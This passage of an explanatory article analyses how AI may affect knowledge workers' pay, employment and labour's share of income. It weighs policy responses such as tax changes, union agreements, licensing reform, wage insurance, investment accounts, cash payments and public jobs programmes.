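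Knowledge workers can lose through lower pay or through unemployment, depending on how fast pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusted immediately, it would be 42% lower, but only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If it adjusted very slowly, 24% would be unemployed, and those who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI.

Several omissions make the scenarios too optimistic for workers. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model doesn't account for whether people can afford to buy what the economy produces. Unemployed knowledge workers would spend less, which could put other people out of work. The model also assumes that displaced workers who change occupation immediately earn the going wage in the new one, whereas laid-off workers have typically earned less for years. And it leaves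 out advances in robotics, so the 33.6% rise in other workers' pay depends on machines remaining unable to do physical work until 2030.

The scenarios may also be too pessimistic because the model assumes that when AI makes a task cheaper, demand for it grows by only about half as much as its cost falls, so knowledge jobs can only shrink. If demand for software or legal advice grows by more than costs fall, some of these occupations could grow. Some outside economists who reviewed the work raised this objection. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what is already visible in the data.

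### An older forecast and the productivity figures since

In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He expected AI to affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks and multiplied that share by an average cost saving of 14.4%. The modest scenario uses almost the same inputs and gives a gain of 0.7%, but by 2030. The extreme scenario applies similar arithmetic to 30% of the economy's tasks. Acemoglu and Korinek's group therefore disagree more about how much work AI will do, and how well, than about economic theory.

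Output per hour has grown quickly since he wrote. Hiring Lab reports that it has been rising since 2023 and was 2.9% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. By the third quarter, the annual increase had slowed to 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These figures are not a direct test of his estimate, because output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, and an effect averaging 0.07 percentage points a year would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

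His estimate of how many tasks AI would affect is easier to check. If AI's share of the economy's work grew from nothing in late 2022 to 1.4% in mid-2026, it rose by about 0.4 percentage points a year. At that pace it would reach about 4.6% in 2034, as he expected. But he wrote before reasoning models and the wide use of agents, and adoption has accelerated since, so his estimate now looks too low.

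### Labour's share of American income

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December. 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) describes the same fall relative to GDP, which in principle equals gross domestic income.

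The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives a higher figure because it covers business output and adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own labour. That figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947. The 60% in Anthropic's model is a conventional round number, so only the model's projected changes, not its levels, are comparable with the official figures.

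Language models cannot have caused most of the decline in labour's share. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts the bureau's measure of that share at 63.9% in early 2000, about 11 percentage points above its present level. In mid-2026, AI did about 1.4% of the economy's work. Even if 90% of that were automation and no new tasks replaced the automated ones, by the model's arithmetic labour's share would fall by only about three-quarters of a percentage point.

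Gulf Daily News lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes of the long decline. In an interview with Fortune (2026), the labour economist Harry Holzer also attributes part of it to workers' loss of political power. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains behind the recent divergence largely predate the AI boom. "Productivity growth protects margins, not income," he wrote in a note quoted by Fortune (2026).

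Workers' total pay can rise even when labour's share of income falls. If income grows from $100 to $110 while labour's share falls from 53% to 50%, total pay rises from $53 to $55. However, Daco found that in the second quarter of 2026, real pay was flat or falling slightly while profit margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP. Other forces created this imbalance, but AI could add to it.

### Taxes on labour and on machines

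Taxes can lead a firm to automate a task that a person does more cheaply. Suppose that, before tax, a task costs $100 in wages or $105 with a machine. If taxes add 25% to the wage and 5% to the cost of the machine, the firm pays $125 for the person or about $110 for the machine, so it chooses the machine even though the machine uses more resources.

Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo argued in 2020 that American taxes have this effect. They estimated effective tax rates of at least 25% on labour and about 5% on software and equipment after the 2017 tax cuts. They calculated that the best balance between the two rates would raise employment by about 4%.

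The case against taxing capital more heavily is that it discourages firms from building data centres, and in Anthropic's model workers do worse when capital is scarce. Cutting taxes on labour avoids that problem but reduces tax revenue. Some people propose taxing AI use instead, but that tax would fall on augmentation as well as automation, so a lawyer who uses a model to check a draft would also pay it.

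Governments may need new taxes to compensate anyone, even if growth is as fast as in the extreme scenario. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says that such growth would give policymakers options "that are unimaginable today". But if taxes took 30% of labour income and 10% of capital income, revenue would rise by only about $1.1 trillion and would fall from 22% to 19% as a share of GDP, because all the new income goes to capital. Raising the $4 trillion needed to compensate knowledge workers would take about 37% of capital owners' additional income.

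### Bargaining and licences

Workers can also negotiate over AI before their employer introduces it. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, won terms on AI after a strike in 2023. Studios may not require a writer to use AI, and they must disclose when material they give a writer comes from a model. They also cannot have a model write the first draft and then pay a writer only the lower fee for a rewrite. Translators who now edit machine drafts for less per word have no comparable protection.

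The writers' agreement shows that workers can protect their pay without banning the technology. But fewer than one in ten private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and an agreement that raises costs can push work towards companies that have not signed it. Nobody has separated the agreement's effect on writers' employment from the effect of the slump in television production.

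Some countries give workers a say by law. In Germany, works councils represent a company's staff, and since 2021 the law has entitled them to an outside expert, at the employer's expense, when they have to assess the introduction of AI. This strengthens their negotiating position but doesn't guarantee workers a share of the savings. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require large companies to report layoffs and unfilled jobs due to AI. Better records would help workers and researchers, although companies would still have to decide which layoffs and unfilled jobs to attribute to AI.

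Licensing can protect a job by reserving tasks for qualified people, as it does for radiologists. It also keeps displaced workers out of other occupations. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) notes that about 24% of American workers hold a licence or certificate, and cites research in which licensing reduced employment and raised prices without a net benefit. It suggests federal money for states that recognise each other's licences or make qualifying quicker, while keeping the rules on what licence holders may do. A paralegal could then retrain as a nurse more quickly, and a hospital would still need a nurse. But people already in the occupation would face more competition for jobs and might earn less.

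### Insurance and retraining

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Suppose a worker who earned $60,000 now earns $51,000, and the scheme covers half the gap for two years. The worker receives $9,000, which is 10% of the $90,000 they would lose over ten years at the lower salary. The main benefit may be a faster return to work. Anthropic's framework cites an American study in which wage insurance paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher income tax, but evidence from Canada and Germany is less encouraging.

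Unemployment insurance already exists and can expand quickly in a recession. Since 1970 an American programme has extended payments when a state's unemployment is high, but it often starts late, and Congress has had to pass emergency extensions. Studies of the 2008 recession and the pandemic found that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families pay for essentials. During the pandemic, many states' computer systems took months to deliver the extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

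Neither kind of insurance reaches graduates whom nobody hired, and they account for much of the possible damage so far. Anthropic proposes monthly payments during a severe downturn to people who have looked for a first job for some time without finding one. The company sells AI models, so it has an interest in the public paying for such support, but it also says it would accept higher taxes. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards argues for repairing the safety net even though she does not expect AI to create a class of permanently idle Americans.

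General government retraining schemes have had mixed results in evaluations, but shorter courses that train people for particular employers and industries have raised participants' incomes significantly. These courses work because the employers have vacancies, so they would help much less if models were automating the same tasks at every firm.

### Cash, shares or jobs

If a growing share of income goes to owners of capital, one response is to give everyone some capital. The federal government has created investment accounts for children, with a first deposit at birth. Anthropic proposes extending them to adults in exposed occupations and funding them partly with shares in AI companies. Account holders would share in any gains to capital without having to prove that they lost a job to AI.

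Small accounts grow slowly, however. A deposit of $1,000 that earns 6.5% a year is worth about $3,100 after 18 years. At the same return, an account would need to hold about $154,000 to pay someone $10,000 a year. Shared ownership can therefore spread gains over a generation, but it does little for a clerk who loses a job next year.

Cash arrives faster, but equal payments would not fully compensate the workers who lose the most. If the government divided $4 trillion among about 270 million American adults, each would get nearly $15,000 a year. In the extreme scenario, roughly 100 million knowledge workers would lose an average of about $40,000 each. Payments based on actual losses would compensate them more fully, but officials would have to decide which losses AI had caused.

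Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, objects to both universal cash and universal shares. In *On AI* (2026), he argues that such plans undervalue the purpose and social contact people get from work, and would leave little money for creating jobs. He wants the government to aim for full employment and to use the gains from AI to pay for work in care, education and public services. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (The American Prospect, 2026), Representative Greg Casar similarly proposes a mass employment programme.

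Sperling's best economic argument is that when employers compete for staff, even people whose jobs AI never threatens can bargain for more. Irwin and Brown quote him as saying, "Tighter job markets give workers options." Payments made only to displaced workers would not have the same effect, but a guaranteed income might, because someone who can pay the rent without a job can turn down a bad offer.

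His historical evidence is weaker. In the 1930s President Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him that cheques would cost less than public jobs, but Roosevelt chose jobs. Participants in one of his programmes, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. This does not show that jobs helped people more than the same money in cash would have. The participants were also mostly young men at the start of their careers, and a 55-year-old insurance clerk may gain less from being sent into care work.

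Matt Bruenig, a writer on welfare policy, doubts that AI requires a new system. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026), he argues that unemployment benefits, free education and guaranteed health care are already ways to support people without jobs, and that higher productivity makes them easier to afford. Most Americans, among them children, retired people and full-time carers, are not working at any given time. Bruenig makes a strong case that a richer country could afford these programs, but a less convincing one that voters would support millions of working-age adults indefinitely, which Sperling doubts.

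The choice between cash and public jobs also depends on what the jobs produce. Suppose a care job costs the government $70,000 a year, including training and supervision, and supporting the same person with cash costs $40,000. The job is the better use of money if the care is worth more than $30,000 to the people who receive it, or somewhat less if the worker also values having the job. The care could plausibly be worth that much where families are waiting for a carer. This becomes less likely as a programme grows and has to find useful work for people who have neither the training nor the desire to do it.
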